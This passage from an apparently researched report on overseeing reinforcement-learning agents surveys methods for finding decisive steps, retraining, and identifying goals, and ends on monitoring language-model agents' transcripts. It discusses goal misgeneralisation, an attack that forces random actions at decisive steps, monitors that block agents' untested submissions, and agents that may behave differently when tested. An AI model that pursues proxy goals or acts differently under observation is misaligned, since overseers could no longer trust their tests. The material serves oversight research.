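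The optimized agent does better than either figure. It completed an average of 3.6 levels per game, with two frogs reaching lilypads in each level. Over 2,000 games, that makes at least 14,400 successful crossings and 2,395 drownings, a success rate of at least about 86 per cent. An agent this skilled would gain from crossing even with the penalty of 10,000. But an agent that is still learning drowns much more often, and it may stop trying to cross before it becomes this skilled.

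How soon the agent gives up on the jump depends on the initial Q-values. Suppose each Q-value moves a tenth of the way towards the latest result, and γ is 0.95. If the Q-values start at 0, a single drowning with the penalty of 10,000 lowers the value of that jump to about −1,000. Each of the other moves loses 1 point, and with discounting these losses add up to −20 at worst. Deaths on the road lower the values of those moves further, but not close to −1,000. Even at the starting temperature of about 20, the agent would practically never try the jump again in that situation.

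Either a smaller penalty or higher initial Q-values would keep the agent trying the jump. With the penalty of 200, the same drowning lowers the jump's value only to −20. With initial Q-values of 5,000 and the penalty of 10,000, the value falls to about 3,975. The other moves also start at 5,000 but lose value whenever the agent tries them without getting nearer to a lilypad, so the jump eventually has the highest value again.

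Either change alone might therefore be enough. The overseer can check by training the two missing combinations, several times each to allow for chance. If raising the initial Q-values works by itself, the designer can keep the heavy penalty, which matters if drowning really is much worse than the other ways of losing a life.

Deaths in the river rise from 0 for the fear-water agent to 2,395 for the optimized one, so an overseer who judged the repair by that count would reject it. Deaths per crossing are a fairer measure, but still not sufficient. The high-vision agent drowned in at most about 9 per cent of its crossings, compared with up to 14 per cent for the optimized agent, yet it played much worse because it ran out of moves. It also rarely reached the later levels, so the logs it faced in the river were slower.

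### Finding the steps that decided the result

Several methods automate part of this work. They look for the time steps that decided an episode's result, then change the policy or resume training there.

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) identifies the important time steps in an episode from recorded states, actions and final rewards, without access to the agent's networks. It trains a model to predict the episode's final reward. A neural network first turns each time step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how related quantities vary together, then captures similarities between steps and between episodes. Finally, the model predicts the reward from a weighted sum over the time steps, and the weights show how important each step is.

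To correct an agent's mistakes, researchers collect games that it lost and find the five consecutive steps that mattered most in each. They replay each game up to ten times with random actions at those steps. Whenever a replay ends in a win, they store the states and the random actions in a table. The agent then takes the stored action if its current state is almost identical to one in the table, and otherwise follows its old policy.

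Over 500 test games, the patch raised the win rate by 2.8 percentage points in Pong, 1.2 in Kick-And-Defend, and 2.9 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated runner has to get past a blocker. These gains are small. If an agent wins about half its games, its win rate over 500 games has a standard error of 2.2 points, although Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment three times.

Choosing the wrong steps can make the agent play worse. Guo and colleagues tried four other ways of finding the important steps, and three of them lowered the win rate in Pong, by up to 3.7 points. They explain that the table then overrides the old policy too often. Luck may also fill the table with actions that had nothing to do with winning. If a replay has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a win whatever the agent does at those steps, ten replays will include at least one win 97 per cent of the time.

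Changing what the agent sees had a much larger effect. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a hostile blocker had learned to fall over on purpose, which somehow made the runner fall too. In the games the runner lost, the important steps coincided with this trick. Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, and the runner's win rate rose by 35 points. The result applies to that opponent, and a runner that cannot see an ordinary blocker may do worse.

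Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) say in *StateMask* that EDGE struggles with long episodes, and they instead test directly which actions matter. At each step, a second network, called the mask, either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. They train the mask to replace as many actions as it can without changing the agent's total reward. In Pong, it can replace the agent's moves while the ball is flying towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle. A step is important if the mask is likely to keep the agent's action.

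They then replayed recorded games up to the decisive steps and continued training from there to the end of each game. The table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, for each method of choosing the steps. The value function method picks states by their estimated value.

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.87 | +1.13 | +0.53 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +2.42 | +0.07 | +1.07 |
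| Connect 4 | +2.40 | +2.00 | +1.47 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | +0.47 | 0.00 | +0.13 |

Cheng and colleagues also used the mask to attack the agents. Forcing random actions at the most important 10 per cent of steps lowered the win rate by 85 percentage points in Pong and 83 in StarCraft II. Knowing where an agent's decisions matter evidently helps much more in making it lose than in making it win. One reason is that these agents were already good. The Pong agent must have been winning at least 85 per cent of its games before the attack, so it had little room to improve.

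### Mixing decisive states with ordinary starts

Training only from decisive states can also make an agent worse, because it may overfit to them. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, therefore mix them with ordinary starting states:

1. With probability p, the program runs the policy as it was before retraining, uses a mask to find the most important state in that run, and starts the next training episode there. Otherwise, it uses an ordinary start.
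2. The agent continues learning by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.
3. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. One network tries to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. It predicts badly for states it has seldom seen, and the bonus is proportional to the squared error.

They tested this on four simulated robots and four applied tasks. In the table, higher is better. "PPO only" means further training from ordinary starts, and "random states" means RICE with states picked at random from the agent's runs instead of by the mask.

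| Task | Before | PPO only | Decisive states only | Random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
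| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Evading a malware detector (%) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

RICE did best on all eight tasks, but on the robot tasks, further training alone achieved between 76 and 95 per cent of RICE's improvement. On the applied tasks, further training alone achieved less than half, and the comparison with random states shows that the choice of states mattered. In driving and network defence, training only from decisive states left the agent worse than before. RICE worked best when it used decisive states for a quarter or half of the episodes.

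The method depends on what the old policy already visits. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the retrained policy can fall short of the best possible one. The limit is proportional to the largest value, over all states, of

d*(s) / d(s),

where d*(s) is the share of time that the best policy spends in s, with later steps discounted, and d(s) is the share for the policy that supplies the restart states. If the best policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a state and the other policy spends 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 100. If the other policy never goes there, the ratio is infinite and the limit gives no assurance at all.

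The fear-water agent is in this situation because its frog never rides on a log in the test runs, so no method that picks restart states from those runs can choose a state where it does. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes EDGE and related methods as limited in judging the importance of unseen states. The overseer would have to deliberately start this agent's frog on the logs.

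If the agent already acts correctly in an important state, restarting there teaches it little. Cheng and colleagues suggest filtering the states by their prediction errors, which logs like those Sequeira and Gervasio collect already contain.

### When should a person take over?

Retraining takes time and may fail, so the overseer may prefer to let a person act in the states where the agent is weak. The person then has to recognise those states. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose preparing people by showing them the agent's critical states. In these, a random action would be much worse than the best one:

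max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a threshold. Unlike the HIGHLIGHTS formula, this one distinguishes a state with one fatal move out of four from a state with three. If good moves are worth 3,000 and fatal ones 0, the difference is 750 with one fatal move and 2,250 with three.

A person who has seen the agent's critical states can compare them with what they consider critical. If the agent treats a red light as critical and stops, the person can leave it in control at red lights. If a pedestrian crossing the road never appears among the critical states, the person should be ready to take over when a pedestrian crosses.

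Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to errors in a set of critical states. They showed most of their 72 participants a hand-made set for Pong with at most one error, and told the rest only that the policy wins 95 per cent of its games. Seeing the agent make a wrong move in a critical state clearly lowered people's trust, but leaving a critical state out of the set did not, although that kind of error should prompt people to take control. Almost half of those who saw a set without errors would still have taken control in a critical state, even though they had watched the agent handle similar states correctly.

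The main study used two policies for driving on a motorway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed on average once every 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed almost as rarely, once every 640, but failed in some simple traffic situations. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 time steps for each policy, sorted the most critical 10 per cent into ten clusters, and took the most critical state from each cluster. Each of the sixty participants saw these states, ten random states or a one-minute drive.

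Only people who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but that difference was not significant.

They were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy. This means fewer needless takeovers with the better policy, but it could mean more missed failures with the worse one. Participants only rated how likely they were to take control in particular situations, so the study did not measure how many crashes they would have prevented. A person in a moving car would also have to notice the danger in time.

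### When should the agent ask for help?

The agent can also ask a person for help itself. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest it could do so in situations it has rarely met or where its choice of action is uncertain. A simple rule is to ask whenever its confidence falls below a threshold.

A request is worthwhile if

p × h × C > I,

where p is the chance that the agent is about to fail, h is the chance that the person prevents the failure, C is the cost of a failure and I is the cost of an interruption. With p = 0.02, h = 0.8, C = 100 and I = 1, the left side is 1.6, so the agent should ask.

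The agent doesn't know p, and confidence is only a rough substitute, so any threshold will miss some failures and cause some needless interruptions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 would lead to a failure. With a low threshold, it asks 500 times and catches 60 of the failures. With a higher one, it asks 2,000 times and catches 90. If the person always prevents a failure when asked, and an interruption costs 1, the totals are:

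| | Needless requests | Missed failures | Total cost if a failure costs 100 | Total cost if a failure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 440 | 40 | 4,500 | 1,300 |
| High threshold | 1,910 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,200 |

The higher threshold is better only if a failure is more than 50 times as bad as an interruption. It also produces 21 needless requests for every useful one, so a person may start to ignore them.

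No single confidence threshold for asking for help will suit every agent. The Hopper agent performed very well with an average confidence of −0.8, yet a threshold of zero would make it ask for help most of the time. The fear-water agent would hardly ever ask, because at the test temperature it takes nearly the same action every time. To set a threshold, the overseer can sort the time steps of a test log by confidence and count how often a failure followed soon after. This also shows whether low confidence predicts failure for that agent.

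The request for help must also come early enough for a person to respond. In the Frogger clips, 21 time steps last about five seconds, so a person who takes two seconds to react needs about eight time steps of warning. An agent that becomes uncertain only when a car is one time step away cannot get help in time.

The person's answers can then serve as training data. Cheng and colleagues mention earlier methods in which people, including non-experts, point out what the agent should have done before a failure or must not do. They note that this is difficult when many actions are possible, and that the person has to find the decisive steps.

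### Collecting the log again

When retraining changes the policy, the agent visits different states, and the old figures no longer describe it. For example, if a repaired fear-water agent starts to cross the river, its old test log has no data on how it will behave there. The 2,000 games without a drowning don't count towards a safety limit for the new policy, so the overseer has to start counting games again from zero.

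The retraining log cannot replace new test runs. With RICE, up to half of the episodes may start in decisive states, so these states will be far more common in the log than in actual use. The new test runs need ordinary starts and a fixed policy. The overseer should also include situations that the old agent handled well, since a patch can make the agent worse at handling them, and some difficult situations that were not used in retraining. Otherwise, the agent may pass only because it has practised the exact cases in the test.

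Takeovers distort the log as well. If a person steps in before every likely crash, the log contains few crashes and the agent looks safer than it is. The log should therefore mark the person's actions, and counts of the agent's choices should exclude them. To estimate what would have happened without the takeover, the overseer can save the simulator's state at each takeover and let the agent continue from there in a separate run.

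### When a statistic becomes the target

Training an agent directly on the statistic that revealed a problem can make its final behaviour worse. If the agent's visits are uneven, for instance, the designer could reward evenness. This is useful while the agent explores, as in maximum-entropy exploration, but a finished agent should not keep spreading its visits evenly. In the 10-by-10 grid, a large enough reward for evenness would teach the agent to leave the shortest route and wander.

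Some statistics improve without any change in what the agent has learned. Lowering the temperature from 20 to 0.05 makes nearly every choice look certain, including the wrong ones. Adding the left end of the grass strip to the list of intended goals would remove a contradictory goal from the fear-water agent's results but would not make the frog jump.

The fear-water agent's reward punished drowning so heavily that the agent stopped drowning but never completed a level, an example of a measure turned into a target. An overseer can guard against this by keeping some statistics out of the reward and using them only to check the result. Where a bonus is necessary, it can be temporary. In RICE, the bonus for unfamiliar states shrinks towards zero as those states become familiar, so the task's own reward shapes the final policy.

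## What can these records not show about the policy?

The statistics in the earlier sections summarise what an agent did in the states it reached in one simulator. Such a record leaves out some facts about the agent's policy, even if the simulation runs for years.

### Two policies with the same log

The probability that a policy π produces a given trajectory is

P(trajectory) = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

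where ρ(s₀) is the probability that a run starts in s₀. Let W be the set of all states that π can reach from these starts. Now take another policy, π′, that chooses actions exactly as π does in W but differently everywhere else.

Every trajectory that π can produce stays in W, so every factor in the product is the same for π′. The probabilities of these trajectories add up to 1, so π′ cannot produce any others. Both policies therefore generate logs with the same distribution, so no statistic computed from the recorded states, actions and rewards can distinguish them.

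Suppose two Frogger agents never jump onto a floating log. If each were placed on a log next to a lilypad, one would jump to the lilypad and the other into the water. From the usual start, their games show the same visits, choices and deaths. The difference matters as soon as a person hands control to the agent halfway across the river. A rare state inside W is a smaller problem, because a long enough simulation log will contain it and the overseer can put a statistical bound on its frequency.

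Saved Q-values may hint at the difference between these two agents. The value of jumping onto a floating log depends on what the agent would do there, so accurate Q-values for the jump would differ between them. But neither agent ever makes the jump, so the records contain no outcome to check the estimates against.

The best reply is to start simulations in chosen states outside W, which works if the simulator can load such states and someone thinks of the right ones. For a small task, the overseer can also give the policy each possible observation and record its action without running the game. Frogger has at most 1,080 possible observations, and a foolish action matters only for observations that could arise after deployment.

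### One behaviour, several goals

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to recover a reward function from an agent's behaviour, but more than one reward function always fits. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when two reward functions favour the same actions in every recorded situation but different actions elsewhere.

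The fear-water agent does not enter the river, which is consistent with a huge penalty for drowning, a small reward for standing on the grass, or no reward for lilypads. An agent trained with any of these might stay off the floating logs.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that training can leave the same ambiguity. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It could still get through the level but pursued something other than the coin, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

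In the training levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, so a log looks the same whether the agent is running to the coin or just to the right. The earlier check for unexpected goals would probably find nothing wrong either, since the agent's values would be highest at that end of the level.

The value function can also suggest a different goal from the one the policy pursues. Langosco and colleagues studied an agent whose network had separate outputs for the policy and the value. On 950 images, the value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the value was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. An overseer who looked for goals in the local maxima of the value function would have concluded that the agent was trying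 to reach the wall. The Frogger agents' policy and values cannot diverge in exactly this way, because these agents choose actions directly from their Q-values.

### What later work found about misdirected goals

A little variety in training can greatly reduce the problem, but the amount needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues achieved this by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on the location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

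*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin even though the coin was always on the right in its rewarded training levels. The agent kept learning on the test levels, without rewards. This is easier than the original problem, in which the agent saw no test levels before the test.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can miss a policy that pursues an unintended goal, which they call a proxy. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best return for the true goal by more than C. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, training stops within 0.02 of the best average return, and at most 2 per cent of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can then meet this training standard. If 90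 per cent of levels are distinguishing after deployment and C is 0.5, the same policy can fall short by more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average.

Their theorem proves that such a failure is possible but doesn't give its probability. In CoinRun, after all, even 2 per cent made a large difference.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks the levels with the largest regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves it away from the corner, so the agent has to learn to look for it. They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of these levels. Current training methods do not always find such a policy, and some of their agents still pursued the proxy. The guarantee also requires a simulator that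 contains levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training history affects an agent's goals. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them on a second object. Each agent then played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and used the difference in scores to predict the agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly consistent, although training did not require them to be.

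Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. But in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. An overseer therefore cannot rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

Brown and Young also found that agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the agent's preferences. A simple model could predict many of these preferences from the training history, so the overseer should keep that history along with the test log.

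### Can tests identify the goal?

An overseer can distinguish between two suspected goals by placing the agent in a situation where they require different actions, as in the test with the moved coin. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a result by Amin and Singh that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result requires that the observer can design the environments freely and see everything relevant, and that the agent acts optimally in all of them. The agents in this report don't meet the last condition. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal states.

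Behaviour can at least help distinguish a capable agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. Langosco and colleagues compared the probability of a path for an agent heading towards some goal with its probability for an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably went to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that got stuck after its starting position changed had a probability of 0.07. The calculation treated every accessible square as a possible goal, which soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

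Identifying an agent's goal is also easier with a short list of candidates. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, asked 100 people to identify the goal of an unknown Ms Pacman agent from explanations of its decisions. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Explanations that showed what was likely to follow an action were significantly more effective than the baseline explanations. But the participants started with a list of the possible goals, which an overseer looking for an unintended goal does not have.

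For many decisions, the overseer only needs to know what the agent will do in situations where the plausible goals lead to different actions, and does not need to identify the goal itself.

### Association and cause

A log shows which things happen together, and it is tempting to conclude that one causes the other. Sequeira and Gervasio's framework produces rules of the form "if these features are present, so are those" and evaluates them by lift. For two features A and B,

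lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

In the earlier example for the Jaccard index, there was a car to the north in 300 steps, to the south in 250, and on both sides in 160. If the log has 1,000 steps, independent features would occur together in about 75 of them, so the lift is 160/75 = 2.13.

Sequeira and Gervasio write that such rules can be used to determine causal explanations, but lift measures only association. Its value is the same if A and B are swapped, so it can't show which one causes the other. The two cars in the example tend to appear together because the frog is in the middle of the road, not because one car causes the other to appear. The causal claim also conflicts with their footnote, mentioned earlier, that the framework's outputs "are not" explanations.

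In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined a similar leap in work on saliency maps. A saliency map is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers. The papers used the maps to suggest an explanation of behaviour in 40 of these claims, and gave further or more direct evidence for only 3. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

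They then tested three claims with a simulator that let them change the state of a game directly:

- In Breakout, the map lit up around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The highlighting became weaker when the gap moved left and stronger when it moved right, and it didn't follow the gap even when they moved the ball and paddle too.
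- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as prominent on the map as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the rewards the agent collected, by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same.
- Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more prominent as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the measurements did not support this impression, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the map.

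The score experiment shows that the evidence can mislead in both directions. The agent's play depended on the score display, but the saliency maps could not show how. The experiments cover only two games and one type of agent, so other maps may be more reliable. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested.

The same applies to patterns in a log. The overseer can test a claim about a cause by saving a state, changing only the supposed cause and letting the agent continue. The table gives examples for agents from earlier sections.

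| Claim suggested by a log | Change to make | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The frog steps aside because of the car to the north | Remove that car | The frog still steps aside |
| The high-vision agent avoids the left side of the road because cars enter there | Mirror the traffic | The agent still avoids the left side |
| Confidence in the aircraft drops because the ground troops are under fire | Remove the attackers | Confidence still drops |

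Suppose a Frogger agent went north in 20 per cent of the steps with a car to the north and in 90 per cent of those without one. The overseer changes "car" to "empty" in the observations with a car to the north and keeps the other three features. If the agent now goes north in 30 per cent of them, the car to the north accounts for only 10 points of the 70-percentage-point gap in those situations. The rest reflects other differences between the two sets of observations, such as cars to the sides.

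Changing the observation is quick, but it may create a combination that the game could never produce. Atrey and colleagues make this objection to methods that blur or grey out pixels, since a network's response to an impossible image may mean little. Changing the game state avoids impossible images but can alter more than intended. For example, if the overseer moves the frog to another lane to test the effect of a car, the frog's distance to the river also changes.

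### When the simulator differs from the world

Situations may arise more or less often in a simulator than in actual use. Suppose an agent fails in 1 per cent of easy episodes and 30 per cent of hard ones. If 2 per cent of simulated episodes are hard, the overall failure rate is 1.6 per cent. If 20 per cent are hard in actual use, the rate is 6.8 per cent, although the policy has not changed. An overseer who knows the real shares can recalculate the overall rate, provided the simulation included enough hard episodes to estimate their failure rate.

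Langosco and colleagues documented the effect of such a change, though between two versions of a game rather than between a game and the real world. Their agent moved through a maze with keys and chests, and earned a reward for each chest it opened with a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it had already collected. In the training log, its habit of collecting keys would have looked like good play.

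A simulator can also be wrong about what happens after an action, and recalculating averages does not correct that error. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far past behaviour can predict an agent's choices when the environment changes. They assume that the agent's internal model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment, and that the agent takes the decision this model rates highest.

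In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Of all patients, 40 per cent have good blood pressure. With A, 20 per cent of all patients have both good blood pressure and a good outcome, compared with 40 per cent with B. If every patient also took another drug that guaranteed good blood pressure, the success rate could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent for A and from 40 to 100 per cent for B, because the records do not show how the 60 per cent without good blood pressure would respond once they had it.

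Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the old records perfectly. In the first, A now succeeds in 20 per cent of patients and B in 80 per cent. In the second, A succeeds in 80 per cent and B in 40 per cent. The system would prescribe B if it had the first model and A if it had the second, and its past behaviour doesn't show which one it has.

Prediction becomes possible if the new condition was already common. Suppose 90 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure, and the share with both good blood pressure and a good outcome was 30 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. With the extra drug, A would succeed in 30 to 40 per cent of patients and B in 80 to 90 per cent, so a competent system would choose B. This works only if the records include both treatments, so less can be learned from a policy that always takes the same action, as the Frogger agents nearly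 do in their test games.

The most direct way to check a simulator against the real environment is to collect a small log there. If 95 per cent of an agent's jumps succeed in simulation, about 5 in 100 real jumps should fail. If 20 fail, the simulator is almost certainly wrong about the jump. The overseer can also vary the simulator's rules, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall, to see which errors would matter. Neither check is enough for an agent that recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

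### What counts as a behaviour?

An overseer who asks why an agent "tailgates" or "avoids water" needs a way to tell how strongly it does so. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, point out that papers on explainable reinforcement learning use the word "behaviour" without a formal definition, and sometimes just mean the policy. They define a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a policy one number:

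m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of all policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A larger m(π) means policy π shows the behaviour more strongly.

The definition is meant for patterns that recur over many episodes. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music service that plays the same song for 10 per cent of requests. The song's frequency needs an explanation, even though no single choice of it does.

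In the examples, m is an average over a fixed set of observations and depends only on the agent's action probabilities. For tailgating, the set contains observations in which the agent's car is close behind another vehicle, and m is the average probability that the agent does anything other than slow down. If the set has three observations, and the agent's probability of slowing down in them is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, then m is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4.

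A behaviour measure avoids a problem with the earlier comparisons, in which the agents visited different states, because it tests every agent on the same observations. For Frogger, the overseer could average the probability of jumping over a fixed set of observations with a floating log to the north, then compare the averages before and after retraining. This would work even though the fear-water agent's test log contains no jumps, and it needs no new simulation runs. If the policy is a neural network, the overseer can also calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the behaviour.

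Rachum and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a simulated four-lane motorway. Over the first four million training steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. After that it drove faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the additional collisions. To measure the dangerous driving, they picked six observations in which steering left, steering right or accelerating had led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the agent's probability of repeating those actions.

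Six hand-picked observations are weak evidence about collisions in general. An agent could learn to avoid these six and crash somewhere else, or find other ways to crash in the same six. The measure also deliberately leaves out consequences and frequency. An agent with a high tailgating score may hardly ever get close to another car, so the overseer still needs the log's visit counts to know how much the score matters.

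Rachum and colleagues discuss further difficulties with choosing the observations. One driver may start to overtake 20 metres behind a car and another 10 metres behind, so a measure that uses only the 20-metre situation would wrongly suggest that the second driver doesn't overtake. Overtaking also takes a sequence of actions, and a measure built from single moments may miss how they fit together. A policy may also choose arbitrary actions in observations it never visits. The fear-water agent's score for jumping could therefore depend partly on initial Q-values that training never changed.

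A behaviour measure makes a pattern precise without explaining it. Rachum and colleagues propose adapting three existing methods for that purpose:

- Data attribution would identify the training experiences that strengthened or weakened the behaviour in a given round of training. It would miss effects on the data that the agent collects in later rounds.
- The Shapley method SVERL would divide the behaviour's score among the features that the agent observes. An exact calculation is practical only for about 20 features or fewer.
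- COUNTERPOL, which looks for the smallest change to a policy that would reach a target return, would instead look for the smallest change that brings the behaviour to a target level. Several different changes may be equally small.

They did not implement any of these adaptations. Their paper shows how to state the question "why does the agent do this so often?" precisely, but no one has yet tested whether the adapted methods give correct answers or help people understand an agent.

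## Do the methods carry over to language-model agents?

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning to use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, in simulated computer environments. The agent's state is all the text so far: its instructions, its reasoning and commands, and the output of each command. Each action is a command or a message. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, the record of a single run, called a transcript, can have hundreds of thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes).

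Every step adds text to the state, so a state cannot recur even within one run, and n(s) is 1 for every state. There are usually no Q-values either. The model outputs a probability for each next token, but these probabilities depend on wording as well as on the choice of action, since two differently worded commands can do the same thing.

An overseer can measure execution certainty by restoring the run to the same point several times, letting the agent continue, and sorting its next actions into types. If six of ten continuations start with a test run, three with an edit and one with a submission, the evenness over the three types is 0.82.

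### Graphs of action types

Counting works again once the analyst groups actions into types. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for software-repair agents in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. They ran two agent programs, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four language models each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from 12 software projects. Each of the eight pairings attempted every problem once, producing 4,000 trajectories.

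Graphectory is a graph with a node for each distinct command and an arrow for each step from one command to the next. Other arrows show how the agent moved between folders, files and parts of files. Most nodes belong to one of three phases: localisation (finding the fault), patching (changing the code) or validation (checking the change). The phase can depend on what came before, so running a test counts as localisation before the first patch and validation after it.

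In one example, SWE-agent fixed the same fault with two models, Devstral and DeepSeek-V3, and the patches were almost the same. Both runs count as successes in a pass rate, but the agent took different steps in each. With Devstral, it took five localisation steps and five patching steps, then one step each of localisation, patching and validation. With DeepSeek-V3, it took six localisation steps and one patching step, and never tested its patch.

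Transition probabilities come from counts, as in Frogger. Of the six steps that followed a patching step in the Devstral run, four were patching, one was localisation and one was validation, so the estimates are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. An agent can return to localisation for two reasons, so Liu and colleagues check whether its last patching action succeeded. If it failed, the agent is probably looking for the fault again, and if it succeeded, the agent is probably looking for suitable tests.

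Successful runs often went through the three phases in order, while unsuccessful ones had larger graphs with more repetition and backtracking. Harder problems also produced larger graphs, so a large graph is weak evidence that the agent chose a bad approach.

*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) displays 3,973 of these trajectories. The table gives the average length of the raw log and the average number of nodes in the graph.

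| Model | OpenHands: lines | OpenHands: nodes | SWE-agent: lines | SWE-agent: nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,004 | 59.9 | 144,587 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,219 | 26.0 | 15,895 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,681 | 19.5 | 7,466 | 12.6 |
| Devstral | 12,446 | 72.5 | 92,314 | 23.5 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent's logs are 72 times as long as OpenHands's, but its graphs are smaller. Log length evidently depends more on how the program writes the log than on how much the agent did.

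Liu and colleagues also built the graph while the agent was working. When the graph showed a long loop or a skipped phase, a monitor warned the agent and could also block its last action, such as submitting an untested patch. They tried this on 86 problems where every repeated run had shown such faults. The faults disappeared in 94.1 per cent of cases, and the share of problems solved rose by 11.9 per cent on average. The rise in problems solved is the better evidence, because the monitor pushes the agent towards the patterns that the first figure measures.

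### Searching and clustering the text

Graphectory leaves out the agent's reasoning because Liu and colleagues found it hard to sort into distinct nodes. Finding out whether an agent cheated or misunderstood its task requires reading the text, and language models now do much of this reading.

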